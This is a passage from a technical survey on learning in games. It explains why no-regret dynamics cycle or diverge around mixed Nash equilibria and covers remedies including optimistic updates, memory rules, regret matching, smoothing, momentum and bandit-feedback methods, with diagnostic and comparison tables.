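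Smaller steps slow the spiral but do not reverse it. With a step size of 0.1/√t in round t, total regret after T rounds is of order √T, so average regret keeps falling. The distance from equilibrium still grows, by about a third over the first million rounds.

### What the replicator equation conserves

Under the replicator equation, ln x_i(k) changes at the rate v_i(k) − u_i. Let x_i* be player i's strategy at an interior equilibrium. Multiplying each rate by x_i*(k) and adding over all options and players gives

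d/dt Σ_i Σ_k x_i*(k) ln x_i(k) = Σ_i (⟨x_i*, v_i⟩ − u_i).

In a two-player zero-sum game, the right-hand side is zero. The payoffs u_i cancel because the game is zero-sum. The terms ⟨x_i*, v_i⟩ cancel too, because each player's equilibrium mixture gives the same expected payoff whatever the opponent does. In the example, the two terms are 3/4 and −3/4. The quantity

H = −Σ_i Σ_k x_i*(k) ln x_i(k)

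therefore never changes.

In the example, this means the product x(1 − x)³ · y(1 − y)³ stays constant. The product is largest at the equilibrium and zero on the edges of the square, so play that starts anywhere else in the interior can't reach the equilibrium or the edges. If both players start from an even mix, the product stays at 1/256 and the probability of row 1 swings between about 0.04 and 0.61 forever. Meanwhile, each player's total regret never exceeds ln 2 (about 0.69), so average regret falls in proportion to 1/t.

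*Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) extends this result to every version of follow the regularized leader in continuous time, even if the players use different penalties. The conserved quantity depends on the penalties. If both players use half the sum of squared probabilities, it is the squared distance from equilibrium as long as no probability reaches zero, so gradient play moves in circles. In larger games the path need not close, but almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. The result also covers networks of players who play zero-sum games in pairs.

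If a zero-sum game has no interior equilibrium, play first moves towards the smallest face of the strategy space that contains all the equilibria. In the version of the two-player example with a third row that always pays 0.74, the equilibrium mixture of rows 1 and 2 dominates row 3 by 0.01. Under the replicator equation, the probability of row 3 therefore decays roughly as e^(−0.01t), and play then circles as before. Mertikopoulos and colleagues conclude that these rules can converge in a zero-sum game only if its sole equilibrium is pure.

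### Volume in the space of running totals

The zero-trace argument describes play only very close to an equilibrium. If all the real parts are zero, it also does not rule out slow convergence. Flokas and colleagues close this gap by studying the players' running totals instead of their strategies.

In continuous time, player i's totals s_i change at the rate v_i. These totals determine x_i, but v_i does not depend on x_i, so it does not depend on the player's own totals. The diagonal entries that were zero near an equilibrium are therefore zero everywhere. By Liouville's formula, the rate at which a region's volume changes is the sum of these entries, integrated over the region. So in every game, a region of possible starting totals may stretch and bend, but its volume stays the same.

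Volume preservation prevents an interior equilibrium from being both stable and attracting. An equilibrium is stable if play that starts close enough stays close, and attracting if such play converges to it. Flokas and colleagues work with differences between a player's totals, since adding the same number to all of them doesn't change play. If an interior equilibrium were stable, these differences would stay bounded when play starts near it. Poincaré's recurrence theorem says that when a flow preserves volume and stays bounded, almost every point returns close to its starting position again and again. Points that keep returning in this way cannot all converge to the equilibrium.

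The argument does not apply at the corners of the simplex, where the totals can grow without limit. Suppose two players use exponential weights with a rate of 1, and the same option leads by 10 for one player and by 20 for the other. Both choose it with probability above 0.9999. If both leads grow at the same rate, they stay 10 apart while the strategies become almost identical. A region of totals can therefore keep its volume while the corresponding set of strategies shrinks to a point.

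The volume argument needs a further step when an equilibrium leaves some options unused. With exponential weights, players who never use certain options stay on the corresponding face of the strategy space. The equilibrium lies in the interior of that face, so the argument applies there. With projected strategies, play near a stable and attracting equilibrium would drop the unused options in finite time, after which the same argument applies. Flokas and colleagues conclude that only strict equilibria can be stable and attracting. Earlier work had shown that all strict equilibria have both properties.

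The theorem assumes continuous time, players who all follow the regularized leader, and payoff vectors that they observe in full and without error. It also assumes that every unused option is strictly worse than the options in use, which holds at all equilibria of almost all games. Play can still approach a mixed equilibrium from special starting points. In the coordination game above, players approach the mixed equilibrium if their initial deviations from it are exactly opposite, but they eventually move away if the deviations are even slightly different from that.

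Play that does not converge to a point may still converge to a set. Boone and Mertikopoulos consider players who act in rounds, some of whom see only the payoff of the option they chose. They study sets of options for which switching to any option outside the set lowers the player's payoff. They find that a set has this property exactly when the strategies that use only its options are stable and attracting as a group. For example, if the row player also had a row that always gave a payoff of −1, the row player would stop using it, and play would continue to move among the other two. Cauvin and colleagues later pointed out a gap in the part of the proof about convergence from a whole neighbourhood of starting points, and proved a continuous-time version.

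### Why finite steps and noise favour the corners

H is a convex function of the running totals, so its graph lies on or above every tangent. In a zero-sum game with an interior equilibrium, the slope of H is zero in the direction of the payoff vectors. An exponential-weights step moves a finite distance in that direction, so H cannot fall and usually rises. In the two-player example with a rate of 0.1, when play is close to equilibrium, its distance from equilibrium grows by about 0.28% a step.

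Cheung and Piliouras (2020) show in *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* that, in zero-sum games, exponential weights with fixed steps expands volume exponentially fast in the space of running totals. Two runs that differ only by a rounding error can therefore end up far apart. Every starting point, even the equilibrium, has other starting points arbitrarily close to it from which both players eventually put nearly all their probability on one option each. If the game has no pure equilibrium, play later leaves that corner, and it approaches corners infinitely often. In coordination games, exponential weights contracts volume instead.

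Play can stay near a corner for a long time because exponential weights changes small probabilities slowly. In the two-player example, row 1's payoff can exceed row 2's by at most 3 in a round. With a learning rate of 0.1, the odds on row 1 can rise by a factor of at most e^0.3, or about 1.35, per round. If the odds have fallen to one in a million, they take at least 47 rounds to become even.

Random errors have a similar effect. A shock to the running totals is equally likely to go in either direction, but such shocks raise H on average because H is convex. Cauvin and colleagues study learning in continuous time, with continual noise in the payoffs that players observe. They prove that in every game, however weak the noise, each player comes arbitrarily close to some pure strategy in finite time. The player may then move away, but approaches a pure strategy infinitely often.

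Noisy play can therefore converge only to a pure Nash equilibrium, and it never converges in a game without one. In one example, an entry deterrence game, about half the starting points lead to a partly mixed outcome without noise, but none does with noise. In a zero-sum game with an interior equilibrium, the average value of H tends to infinity. Play does not settle near any one corner or edge either, because no proper face of the strategy space is stable and attracting. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) reports a similar outcome in discrete time. Under a randomised form of exponential weights, play that leaves a given region in the interior takes infinitely long, on average, to return.

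These results apply to penalties that become infinitely steep at the edge of the simplex, as with exponential weights. They also depend on how noise enters the model. Cauvin and colleagues note that in two older models, where random shocks affect either a population's growth or the way people imitate one another, noise can make pure strategies stable even if they are not equilibria. In their own model, only strict equilibria are stable and attracting, just as without noise.

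### Shapley's cycle

In Shapley's variation on rock-paper-scissors, even the time averages of fictitious play fail to converge. In one version of the game, two players each choose 1, 2 or 3. The row player gets a payoff of 1 if the numbers match. The column player gets a payoff of 1 for choosing the number after the row player's, with 1 counting as the number after 3. All other payoffs are 0. The only equilibrium is for both players to choose each number a third of the time.

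Suppose both players are choosing 1. The row player has no reason to switch, but the column player would do better with 2. The running total for 2 rises every round until it overtakes the total for 1, and the column player switches. Now the row player would do better with 2, and eventually switches as well. Play passes through (1, 1), (1, 2), (2, 2), (2, 3), (3, 3) and (3, 1) before returning to (1, 1).

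Each switch takes longer than the last because the new favourite must overtake a total that has had more time to grow. In the long run, each stay is r ≈ 1.47 times as long as the one before, where r is the real solution of r³ = r² + 1. A full circuit then takes about ten times as long as the previous one. However long the game has lasted, the latest stay makes up about a third of it, so the observed frequencies keep swinging.

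Average regret still falls to zero, because between switches each player uses the option with the largest running total, and their earnings grow as fast as that total. During the cycle, each player's average payoff swings between about 0.41 and 0.59, which is higher than the 1/3 each would average at equilibrium.

### Rules that ignore others' payoffs

In *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) show that no rule in a large class of learning rules, called uncoupled, leads to Nash equilibrium in every game. A rule is uncoupled if a player's adjustments do not depend on the other players' payoffs, though they may depend on the others' strategies. Exponential weights, projected gradient and the replicator equation are all uncoupled. The result does not require players to try to increase their payoffs.

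Their proof uses a game that James Jordan introduced in 1993. Three players stand in a circle, and each chooses between two options. A player receives 1 for differing from the next player and 0 for matching. At the only equilibrium, each player uses each option half the time.

Now suppose player 3's reward for choosing the first option when player 1 chooses the second rises from 1 to about 1.083. Player 3 is then indifferent only if player 1 chooses the first option with probability 0.52, while players 2 and 3 still choose it with probability 1/2. A rule that leads to equilibrium in the new game must keep everyone at rest at (0.52, 1/2, 1/2). But player 1's payoffs are the same in both games, so an uncoupled rule must also keep player 1 at rest at that point in the original game.

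The same is true of every probability close to 1/2. So while the others stay at 1/2, player 1's rate of change is zero whatever player 1 does, and the corresponding diagonal entry of the matrix is zero. The same argument applies to the other players, so the trace is zero and the eigenvalues cannot all have negative real parts. This zero trace comes from the players' ignorance of one another's payoffs, whereas the earlier one came from the linearity of payoffs.

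The theorem covers smooth, deterministic rules that depend only on current strategies, and it requires eigenvalues with negative real parts at the equilibrium. It does not apply to rules designed for a special family of games, such as zero-sum games, where a player's own payoffs reveal the opponent's. It also does not rule out uncoupled rules that reach correlated equilibria. Hart and Mas-Colell suggest, half in jest, a "Coordination Conservation Law", under which either the equilibrium or the process that leads to it must involve some coordination.

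Adding memory or randomness to a learning rule can also help play reach an equilibrium. Toonsi and Shamma study rules with added memory. *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2006) studies random rules, including one whose play almost certainly reaches an approximate equilibrium.

### Equilibria that form a loop

In *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022) ask whether a learning rule can make the equilibria exactly the points to which play can return, allowing for arbitrarily small errors along the way. They prove that for one game with two players and three options each, no continuous, deterministic rule that depends only on current strategies can do this, even if it uses the whole payoff table.

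Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens published the game in 1986. It is degenerate, and its equilibria form a closed loop of six line segments. The loop surrounds a hole, but the strategy space has no holes, so any rule that draws nearby play to the loop must leave some other starting points that never reach it. For the same reason, one cannot push every point of a disc onto its rim without tearing the disc.

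Milionis and colleagues describe a rule that works for nondegenerate games, which include almost all games. Under this rule, play moves straight towards one chosen equilibrium at a speed proportional to the sum of the players' possible gains, so it also stops if it meets another equilibrium on the way. But someone must compute the chosen equilibrium before play begins. Accepting approximate equilibria does not always help. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, no rule can meet the corresponding requirement in the loop game for errors up to about 0.09. For a smaller fixed error, no rule can meet it in any game sufficiently similar to the loop game, including nondegenerate ones.

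Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, argue that the real obstacle in nondegenerate games is computation. They give an efficient method for finding an equilibrium on a given line, so a program that could quickly compute the direction in which the straight-line rule moves from a single point could also quickly find the equilibrium. Every PPAD problem would then be easy. They also describe a more elaborate rule, which divides the strategy space into regions with an equilibrium in each, and show that under a similar assumption this rule is hard to compute.

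An open conjecture is that P = PPAD if there is a learning rule that always converges to an equilibrium and whose individual steps are easy to compute. The known hardness of finding equilibria does not prove this, because such a rule might take exponentially many steps.

*Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria* (Soleymani, Farina and colleagues, 2026) extends the obstacle to rules whose step sizes change over time and to many rules with limited memory. Suppose a rule leaves every point of a target loop fixed and eventually brings all starting points close to the loop. In a space without holes, the loop can shrink continuously to a point. Applying the rule repeatedly to every stage of this shrinking would shrink the loop to a point without leaving its immediate neighbourhood, which is impossible. The general theorem applies to target sets with holes of any dimension.

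The theorem applies to the Kohlberg–Mertens game, but Soleymani and colleagues' examples are not mixed extensions. Their payoffs are quadratic in a player's own strategy, and the target set consists of points where no player can gain to first order by a small change in strategy. The obstruction never arises in a two-player zero-sum finite game, because the equilibria form a convex set, which has no hole. A single point has no hole either, so the theorem does not explain why play circles the single equilibrium of the two-player example. The theorem also does not cover learning rules that are random or discontinuous, that are designed to reach one selected equilibrium, or that keep moving along the target set.

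### Recognising the failures in a run

Average regret can fall in all these cases, so anyone running a learning rule should also record the players' current strategies and how much each player could gain by switching. In the two-player example, on a circle of radius 0.1 around the equilibrium, the sum of the two players' possible gains stays between 0.1 and about 0.42.

| Pattern in the current strategies | Likely cause | How to check |
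|---|---|---|
| Loops of constant size | Very small steps in a zero-sum game | H stays nearly constant |
| Loops that grow at a steady rate | Steps of finite size in a zero-sum game | The growth per loop falls with smaller steps |
| Departure in one direction, then rest at a pure combination | A mixed equilibrium that repels play | The possible gains fall to zero |
| Jumps between corners, each stay longer by a similar factor | A cycle like Shapley's | The time averages keep swinging too |
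| Irregular jumps between corners | Noise, or large steps with exponential weights | Repeat the run with exact payoff vectors, then with smaller steps |

Changing the step size helps to tell a spiral from a repelling equilibrium. Under projected gradient in the two-player example, the radius grows by about 87% per loop with a step size of 0.1, but only about 6.5% with a step size of 0.01. In the coordination version, smaller steps take more rounds to leave the mixed equilibrium, but the growth per unit of time barely changes. Under fictitious play, the current strategies are almost always pure, so jumps between corners are normal and the observed frequencies are a better guide to convergence.

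## Changing the learning rule so that play settles

The current strategies do not always need to settle. To find the value of a two-player zero-sum game, or a safe strategy for it, the players can use exponential weights, let their current strategies circle the equilibrium, and take the time average. Each player needs to store only one extra list of probabilities.

Averaging is harder when the strategies are large. Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Harder Path* that there is no clear way to average strategies stored in neural networks. Averaging also doesn't help people affected by each day's play, because they receive the payoffs of the strategies in use, not those of the average. Outside zero-sum games, the average may not approach a Nash equilibrium.

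### Optimistic steps

Play circles because each player responds to the opponent's current strategy and ignores how it is changing. An optimistic step replaces the payoff vector v_t with v_t + (v_t − v_{t−1}) = 2v_t − v_{t−1}, which is next round's payoff vector if payoffs change by the same amount again.

In the two-player example, with projected gradient and a step size of 0.1, the deviations a and b from the equilibrium probabilities now follow

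a_{t+1} = a_t + 0.2(2b_t − b_{t−1})

b_{t+1} = b_t − 0.2(2a_t − a_{t−1}).

The optimistic rule adds 0.2(b_t − b_{t−1}) to the row player's step. Since b has just changed by about −0.2a, the added term is about −0.04a, which moves the row player about 4% of the way back towards equilibrium. The column player's added term has the same effect. A plain step increases the distance from equilibrium by about 2%, so an optimistic step should reduce it by about 2%.

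For the exact figure, combine the deviations into one complex number, w = a + ib, where i is the square root of −1. The two equations become

w_{t+1} = (1 − 0.4i)w_t + 0.2i·w_{t−1}.

A solution of the form w_t = λᵗ requires λ² − (1 − 0.4i)λ − 0.2i = 0. The quantity under the square root in the quadratic formula is (1 − 0.4i)² + 0.8i = 0.84, so the larger solution is

λ = (1 + √0.84)/2 − 0.2i ≈ 0.958 − 0.2i.

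The larger solution has size √(0.958² + 0.2²), or about 0.979. The other has size 0.20 and dies out within a few rounds. Starting from x = 0.35 and y = 0.25, play spirals outward under plain steps but is within about 0.012 of equilibrium after 100 optimistic steps.

Both players have to take optimistic steps for play to settle. If only the row player does, the distance to equilibrium still grows by about 0.09% a step. The same calculation shows that convergence is fastest at a step size of 0.25, where the distance is multiplied by 1/√2 each step. At step sizes above 1/(2√3), or about 0.289, play moves away from equilibrium.

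Those figures hold only near the equilibrium. Orabona (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Optimistic Multiplicative Weight Update*, highlights a 1980 theorem by Popov that covers every starting point. The theorem applies to a version of the rule with two projections a round, which matches the formula above away from the boundary. It guarantees that play converges to an equilibrium if the step size is below 1/(3L), where L bounds how fast the payoff vectors can change as the strategies change. In the example L is √5, so any step size below about 0.149 guarantees convergence.

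Optimism does not help where the equilibrium repels play in one direction. In the coordination version of the example, a plain step multiplies a shared deviation by 1.2, and an optimistic step multiplies it by about 1.24. The forecast is correct there too, but acting on it moves both players away from the equilibrium faster.

### Optimism with exponential weights

With the same change, exponential weights multiplies each probability by exp(η(2v_t(k) − v_{t−1}(k))) before rescaling. Plain steps tend to raise the quantity H from the previous section, while optimistic steps lower it. Near the equilibrium of the two-player example, with a learning rate of 0.1, each optimistic step shrinks the distance to equilibrium by about 0.28%, whereas each plain step increases it by about 0.28%.

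Convergence is slow near the boundary of the simplex, where exponential weights changes small probabilities slowly. In *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?*, Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026) study zero-sum games with a single, interior equilibrium. They prove that H approaches its minimum geometrically, but that the number of rounds needed grows exponentially in 1/δ, where δ is the smallest probability in the equilibrium, and that this dependence is unavoidable. While play is near the boundary, H is almost flat in the directions in which play moves, so each step lowers it very little.

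Yang Cai and colleagues had already shown that for any number of rounds there is a two-by-two game in which the current strategies still leave a substantial gap after that many rounds, though the gap may have been much smaller in some earlier round. In two-by-two games, Lazarsfeld and colleagues prove that the smallest gap seen in T rounds shrinks at least as fast as T^(−1/2), up to logarithmic factors. Strategies with a small gap can still be far from equilibrium, and in some games the strategies stay far from it in every round up to a given horizon.

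Orabona removed the assumption of a single equilibrium. With a small enough fixed learning rate, optimistic exponential weights converges to an equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game and in a wider class of smooth problems, though the proof gives no convergence rate. The proof was difficult because exponential weights may slow down merely because it is near the boundary, whereas a gradient rule slows down because it is near a solution. ChatGPT helped find the argument that distinguishes the two cases.

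*Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (Fasoulakis, Markakis and colleagues, 2026) analyses a variant in which players look further ahead, using two steps a round. Each player first uses a very large rate to compute a tentative strategy that is almost a best response to the opponent's current one. Both players then update their actual strategies with a small rate, using the payoffs against the tentative ones. The gap shrinks geometrically, at a speed that depends on the game, and it shrinks to zero if the equilibrium is unique. In experiments the rule matched and sometimes beat optimistic gradient steps. However, it needs two payoff evaluations a round, and Fasoulakis and colleagues prove that it loses the no-regret guarantee against an arbitrary opponent.

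### Rules with memory

An optimistic player remembers one old payoff vector. Toonsi and Shamma study a broader family in continuous time, in which each player keeps a record z of past payoffs and responds to the current vector plus a correction. In the simplest case, the record follows the current payoff vector v according to

dz/dt = κ(v − z),

and the player responds to v + γκ(v − z). For large κ, the term κ(v − z) is close to the rate at which v is changing, so the player is responding to a forecast of payoffs γ units of time ahead. Running this in rounds of length 1/κ, with γ = 1/κ, gives exactly 2v_t − v_{t−1}. The correction vanishes when payoffs are constant, so it does not move the equilibrium.

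Toonsi and Shamma prove that for any isolated interior equilibrium of a game with pairwise payoffs, some linear rule with memory makes play converge to it from nearby starting points. Each player still uses only their own payoffs. The previous section's zero-trace argument does not apply, because the memory adds variables with their own diagonal entries. The same rule works for all games close enough to the original. Sometimes only one player needs memory. In a simulation of Jordan's three-player game, play converged even though players 2 and 3 used plain gradient play.

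The theorem shows that suitable coefficients exist, but it gives players no way to find them without knowing the game. No single choice of coefficients works for every game. For any linear rule of this kind that stabilises Jordan's game, multiplying player 1's payoffs by some positive constant makes the equilibrium unstable. For example, if all three players forecast one unit of time ahead and their records follow payoffs very closely, the equilibrium is stable when the constant is between 1/8 and 8, and unstable outside that range. This is awkward because the unit in which a player's utility is measured is arbitrary.

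In a coordination game with two players and two options each, Toonsi and Shamma show that a linear memory rule can hold play at the mixed equilibrium only if the rule is unstable by itself. This follows from a determinant D(s) that is zero whenever some deviation changes as e^(st). The memory term has no effect on constant payoffs, so D(0) depends only on the game, and in the coordination version of the two-player example it is −4. For large s, D(s) is positive. If the memory term is stable, D is continuous for all s ≥ 0, so it is zero at some positive s, and a deviation grows.

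An unstable memory term avoids this, but the correction could then fail to die out even when the payoff vector never changes, so the player might never settle on the best option. Toonsi and Shamma therefore reject these rules as a model of learning. The same sign argument applies to the mixed equilibrium of the three-player example, where D(0) is −2. There seems little reason to stabilise that equilibrium, since each player gets 1 there and would get 4 if all chose A.

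### Regret matching

Regret matching needs no step size and does not depend on the unit of payoff. For each option, the player keeps a running total of how much more that option would have earned than the player did. The player then chooses among the options with positive totals, with probabilities proportional to those totals. In the earlier three-round example, the row player mixed evenly and earned 2.5, while row 1 would have earned 3 and row 2 would have earned 2. The totals are 0.5 and −0.5, so the row player now plays row 1 with probability 1.

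A common variant, regret matching plus, resets negative totals to zero after every round. Over the same three rounds its totals are (1.5, 0), then (1, 0.5), then (0.5, 1), so its next strategy is (1/3, 2/3). It reacts sooner to the column player's switch to column 2 because row 2 has no negative total to offset. Programs that solve poker run one such learner at every decision point. Their guarantees apply to the time-averaged strategy, which requires storing a second copy of a very large table. The current strategies need not converge, and those of both regret matching plus and a version with forecasts do not converge in a zero-sum game with three options per player.

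A further modification by Brian Hu Zhang and colleagues fixes this in two-player zero-sum games. Before each round, the player adds a forecast of the payoffs to the totals, then subtracts the same constant from every total. The player chooses the constant so that the list of positive totals keeps the same length (the square root of the sum of squares). The inverse of that length acts as the step size, because a given payoff difference changes the proportions less when the totals are large.

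In *Why Last-Iterate Scale-Invariant Regret Matching Converges Linearly?*, Li and Huang (2026) explain the result for a version that evaluates payoffs twice a round. They prove that the length always grows to a finite limit, so the step size settles without tuning. They also prove that play converges to a single equilibrium, even if the game has several. If the equilibrium is unique and every unused option is strictly worse, convergence near it is geometric as long as the final step size is below a threshold.

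In a second paper, *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence of Single-Call Scale-Invariant Regret Matching*, Li and Huang (2026) halve the number of payoff evaluations by using the last observed payoff vector as the forecast. The threshold for the step size, measured relative to the strength of the players' interaction, is 1/√3 if they move simultaneously and 2/3 if they take turns. The fastest possible factor is 1/√2 per round. The optimistic gradient steps above have the same threshold and fastest factor, with 2η as the relative step size, because both rules follow the same equation near a mixed equilibrium.

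The proofs do not show that the step size always ends below the threshold. Of 240 random games, 163 tested as having a unique mixed equilibrium, and the step size ended below the threshold in all 163. On a logarithmic scale, convergence was typically 72% as fast as with optimistic gradient steps whose step size was tuned by hand for each game. That seems a modest loss of speed in exchange for not having to tune the step size.

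### Smoothing

All the rules so far leave payoffs linear. An alternative is to add curvature by having each player maximise expected payoff minus β Σ_k x(k) ln x(k), where β is the weight of the penalty. Moving too far now changes the player's own incentives, because each further shift of probability adds more to the penalty than the last. The diagonal entries that were zero become negative, and the penalty pulls play inward.

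The penalty also moves the resting point. In the two-player example, the best responses to the penalised payoffs satisfy

x = 1/(1 + e^(−(4y − 1)/β))

y = 1/(1 + e^((4x − 1)/β)).

With β = 1, the solution is about x = 0.51 and y = 0.26. The column player is almost at the equilibrium probability of 1/4, but the row player uses row 1 twice as often as at equilibrium, so the column player could gain about 0.27 by always choosing column 2. A smaller β brings the resting point closer to equilibrium but also weakens the inward pull.

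So and Ma study players who move a fraction η of the way towards their smoothed best response in each round. Near the resting point of the two-player example, each round multiplies a deviation by 1 − η ± iηr, where r = (4/β)√(x(1 − x)y(1 − y)). Deviations shrink only if η < 2/(1 + r²). When β is small, r is about 0.75/β, so the upper limit on η is roughly proportional to β². The last column below uses the η that gives the fastest convergence.

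| β | Resting point (x, y) | Sum of the players' possible gains | Largest stable η | Rounds to halve a small deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51, 0.26 | 0.29 | Any below 1 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.28, 0.23 | 0.054 | 0.035 | 79 |
| 0.01 | 0.253, 0.247 | 0.0055 | 0.00036 | 7,800 |

For any number of players, So and Ma prove that the error shrinks as T^(−1/2) over T rounds, up to logarithmic factors, when play starts close enough to a suitable equilibrium. Ten times the accuracy therefore takes about a hundred times as many rounds.

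Suitability depends on the matrix M that describes how each player's payoffs respond to the others' deviations. In So and Ma's definition, an equilibrium is uniformly stable if the eigenvalues of M stay purely imaginary however each player's responses are rescaled. The rescaling represents different penalties, which make players respond more strongly in some directions than in others.

The equilibrium of the two-player example has this property, because rescaling changes only the speed of the circling. If a game has only one equilibrium, and that equilibrium and all the strategies near it have the property, smoothed play can get as close to the equilibrium as desired with any smooth penalty. If an equilibrium lacks the property, some penalties make smoothed play unstable once β is small enough, whatever the value of η. The mixed equilibria of the coordination game and the three-player example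 lack the property. So and Ma extend the convergence result to equilibria that leave some options unused, provided those options are strictly worse.

They also interpret this condition economically. If it holds throughout a neighbourhood of a mixed equilibrium, the players cannot all gain by moving together to another point nearby. In the three-player example, by contrast, each player chooses A half the time at the mixed equilibrium and expects 1, but if all three raised the probability to 0.6, each would expect 4 × 0.6³ + 0.4, or about 1.26. Learning moves away from this equilibrium, which can benefit everyone. A strict equilibrium can be stable even when everyone would prefer another outcome, as when all three choose B although all would prefer to choose A.

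The phrase "collectively rational" in the title does not convey that the result counts only the part of a player's payoff that depends on that player's own choice. If each player in the two-player example received the earlier bonus of 10 whenever the other chose their first option, both would gain if they both chose their first options more often, but learning would still lead to the old equilibrium. The theorem rules out only joint gains that show up in the players' own incentives, and many real conflicts between private and common interest involve gains that do not.

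### Momentum

A learning rule can also include momentum. Under exponential weights in continuous time, each option's running total grows at a rate equal to that option's payoff. Lotidis, Giannou and colleagues (2024), in *Accelerated Regularized Learning in Finite N-Person Games*, instead make the payoff determine the total's acceleration, with friction that fades over time. The idea comes from Nesterov's accelerated gradient method, a standard tool for minimising convex functions.

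Momentum makes convergence to a strict equilibrium much faster. Near the outcome where all three players choose A, A's payoff exceeds B's by about 3. Under the plain rule, A's lead grows as 3t and the odds of choosing B fall as e^(−3t). With momentum and no friction, the lead grows as 1.5t² and the odds fall as e^(−1.5t²). After four units of time, the odds have fallen by a factor of about 160,000 under the plain rule and 26 billion with momentum. Lotidis and colleagues prove that convergence with momentum stays faster than geometric in discrete rounds, even if players see only the payoff of the option they chose.

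Momentum does not help at mixed equilibria and can do harm. If both players in the two-player example use gradient play with momentum and no friction, their strategies spiral outward instead of circling, and deviations from equilibrium grow roughly as eᵗ. Anticipating the opponent corrects the circling, but momentum keeps a player moving in a direction that may already be out of date.

### Learning from realised payoffs

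The versions of optimistic steps and regret matching described above use the whole payoff vector. A player who sees only the payoff of the option they chose faces a conflict between learning and settling, because near a mixed equilibrium their options are almost equally good and they learn little about the game from their payoffs.

Fiegel and colleagues turn this into a lower bound. In their two-by-two games, one player must estimate a small payoff difference ε while the opponent is at a distance d from equilibrium. The difference changes the player's average payoffs only in proportion to εd, so each round adds information proportional to (εd)². If d shrinks as t^(−1/4), the information after T rounds is proportional to ε²√T, and the player cannot detect an ε much smaller than T^(−1/4). If the opponent settled faster, the player would learn even less.

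If the players do not see each other's choices, the gap of the current strategies therefore cannot shrink faster than T^(−1/4) with high probability, or T^(−1/3) in expectation, while the gap of an average can shrink as T^(−1/2). At the high-probability rate, reducing the gap tenfold takes at least 10,000 times as many rounds, compared with 100 times as many for the average. Requiring the current strategies to settle slows convergence much more here than it does when players see their payoff vectors.

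One of the first rules to match the bound required a random number shared by both players, so that they would explore in the same rounds, and another had to be tuned to a fixed number of rounds. *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier* (Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule that needs neither. Each player uses the penalty −Σ_k ln x(k), which rises steeply as any probability approaches zero and so keeps every option in use. The weight of the penalty decreases as play goes on. With high probability, the gap is of order t^(−1/4) in every round t, up to logarithmic factors.

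The problem is much easier when the player sees the opponent's choice, because the player then knows which cell of the table each payoff came from. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games…* (Hait, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule that estimates the table, solves the estimated game with the same kind of penalty, and changes strategy only about log t times in t rounds. Its current strategies reach the T^(−1/2) rate. Seeing the opponent's choice is a realistic assumption for firms that see their rivals' prices, but less realistic for a commuter who sees only how long a trip took.

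In some problems, a player observes the expected payoff of the mixed strategy rather than the noisy payoff of a randomly drawn option. Maiti, Zhang and colleagues (2026) obtain a T^(−1/4) rate for this case in *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^{-1/4}) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems*. Their rule also works when the strategies form a general convex set. They caution that the two kinds of feedback are too different for a direct comparison.

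### Which rule to use

"Geometric" in the table means that the gap eventually shrinks by at least a fixed factor each round, where the factor depends on the game.

| Game | What a player sees | Goal | Rule | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any finite game | Payoff vector | Low regret | Exponential weights | Average regret of order T^(−1/2) |
| Two-player zero-sum | Payoff vector | The value or a safe strategy | Exponential weights, averaged | Gap of order T^(−1/2) |
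| Two-player zero-sum | Payoff vector | Current strategies that settle | Optimistic gradient steps | Geometric, with a small enough step size |
| Two-player zero-sum, unknown payoff scale | Payoff vector | Current strategies that settle | Scale-invariant regret matching | Geometric near equilibrium, below the threshold |
| Two-player zero-sum | Own realised payoff | Current strategies that settle | Mirror descent with a logarithmic penalty | Gap of order T^(−1/4) |
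| Two-player zero-sum | Own realised payoff and opponent's choice | Current strategies that settle | The rule of Hait and colleagues | Gap of order T^(−1/2) |
| Any number of players, a single mixed equilibrium with uniform stability around it | Payoff vector | Approximate equilibrium | Smoothed best responses, small steps | About T^(−1/2), from nearby |
| Pairwise payoffs, isolated interior equilibrium | Payoff vector, with a rule designed for the game | Holding play at that equilibrium | Memory | Convergence from nearby only |
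| Any finite game with a strict equilibrium | Payoff vector or realised payoff | Speed | Momentum | Faster than geometric, from nearby |

Several rates are still unknown. With full payoff vectors, Fasoulakis and colleagues give t^(−1/2) as the best rate for current strategies that holds for all zero-sum games of a given size, whatever their payoffs. Hait and colleagues cite other methods that achieve 1/t, so t^(−1/2) is better read as the best rate for optimistic and similar gradient steps. Nobody knows whether a geometric rate can depend on the number of options alone. For optimistic exponential weights, Lazarsfeld and colleagues' T^(−1/2) bound on the best round covers only two-by-two games, and Orabona's theorem gives no rate when there are several equilibria.

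Less is known outside two-player zero-sum games. *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games* (2026) reports geometric convergence rates for harmonic games, a class that models conflicting interests among any number of players. For mixed equilibria without uniform stability, So and Ma believe that almost all penalties lead to instability, but they have proved only that some do. They also ask whether any learning rule leads players away from a bad mixed equilibrium in a direction that benefits all of them.
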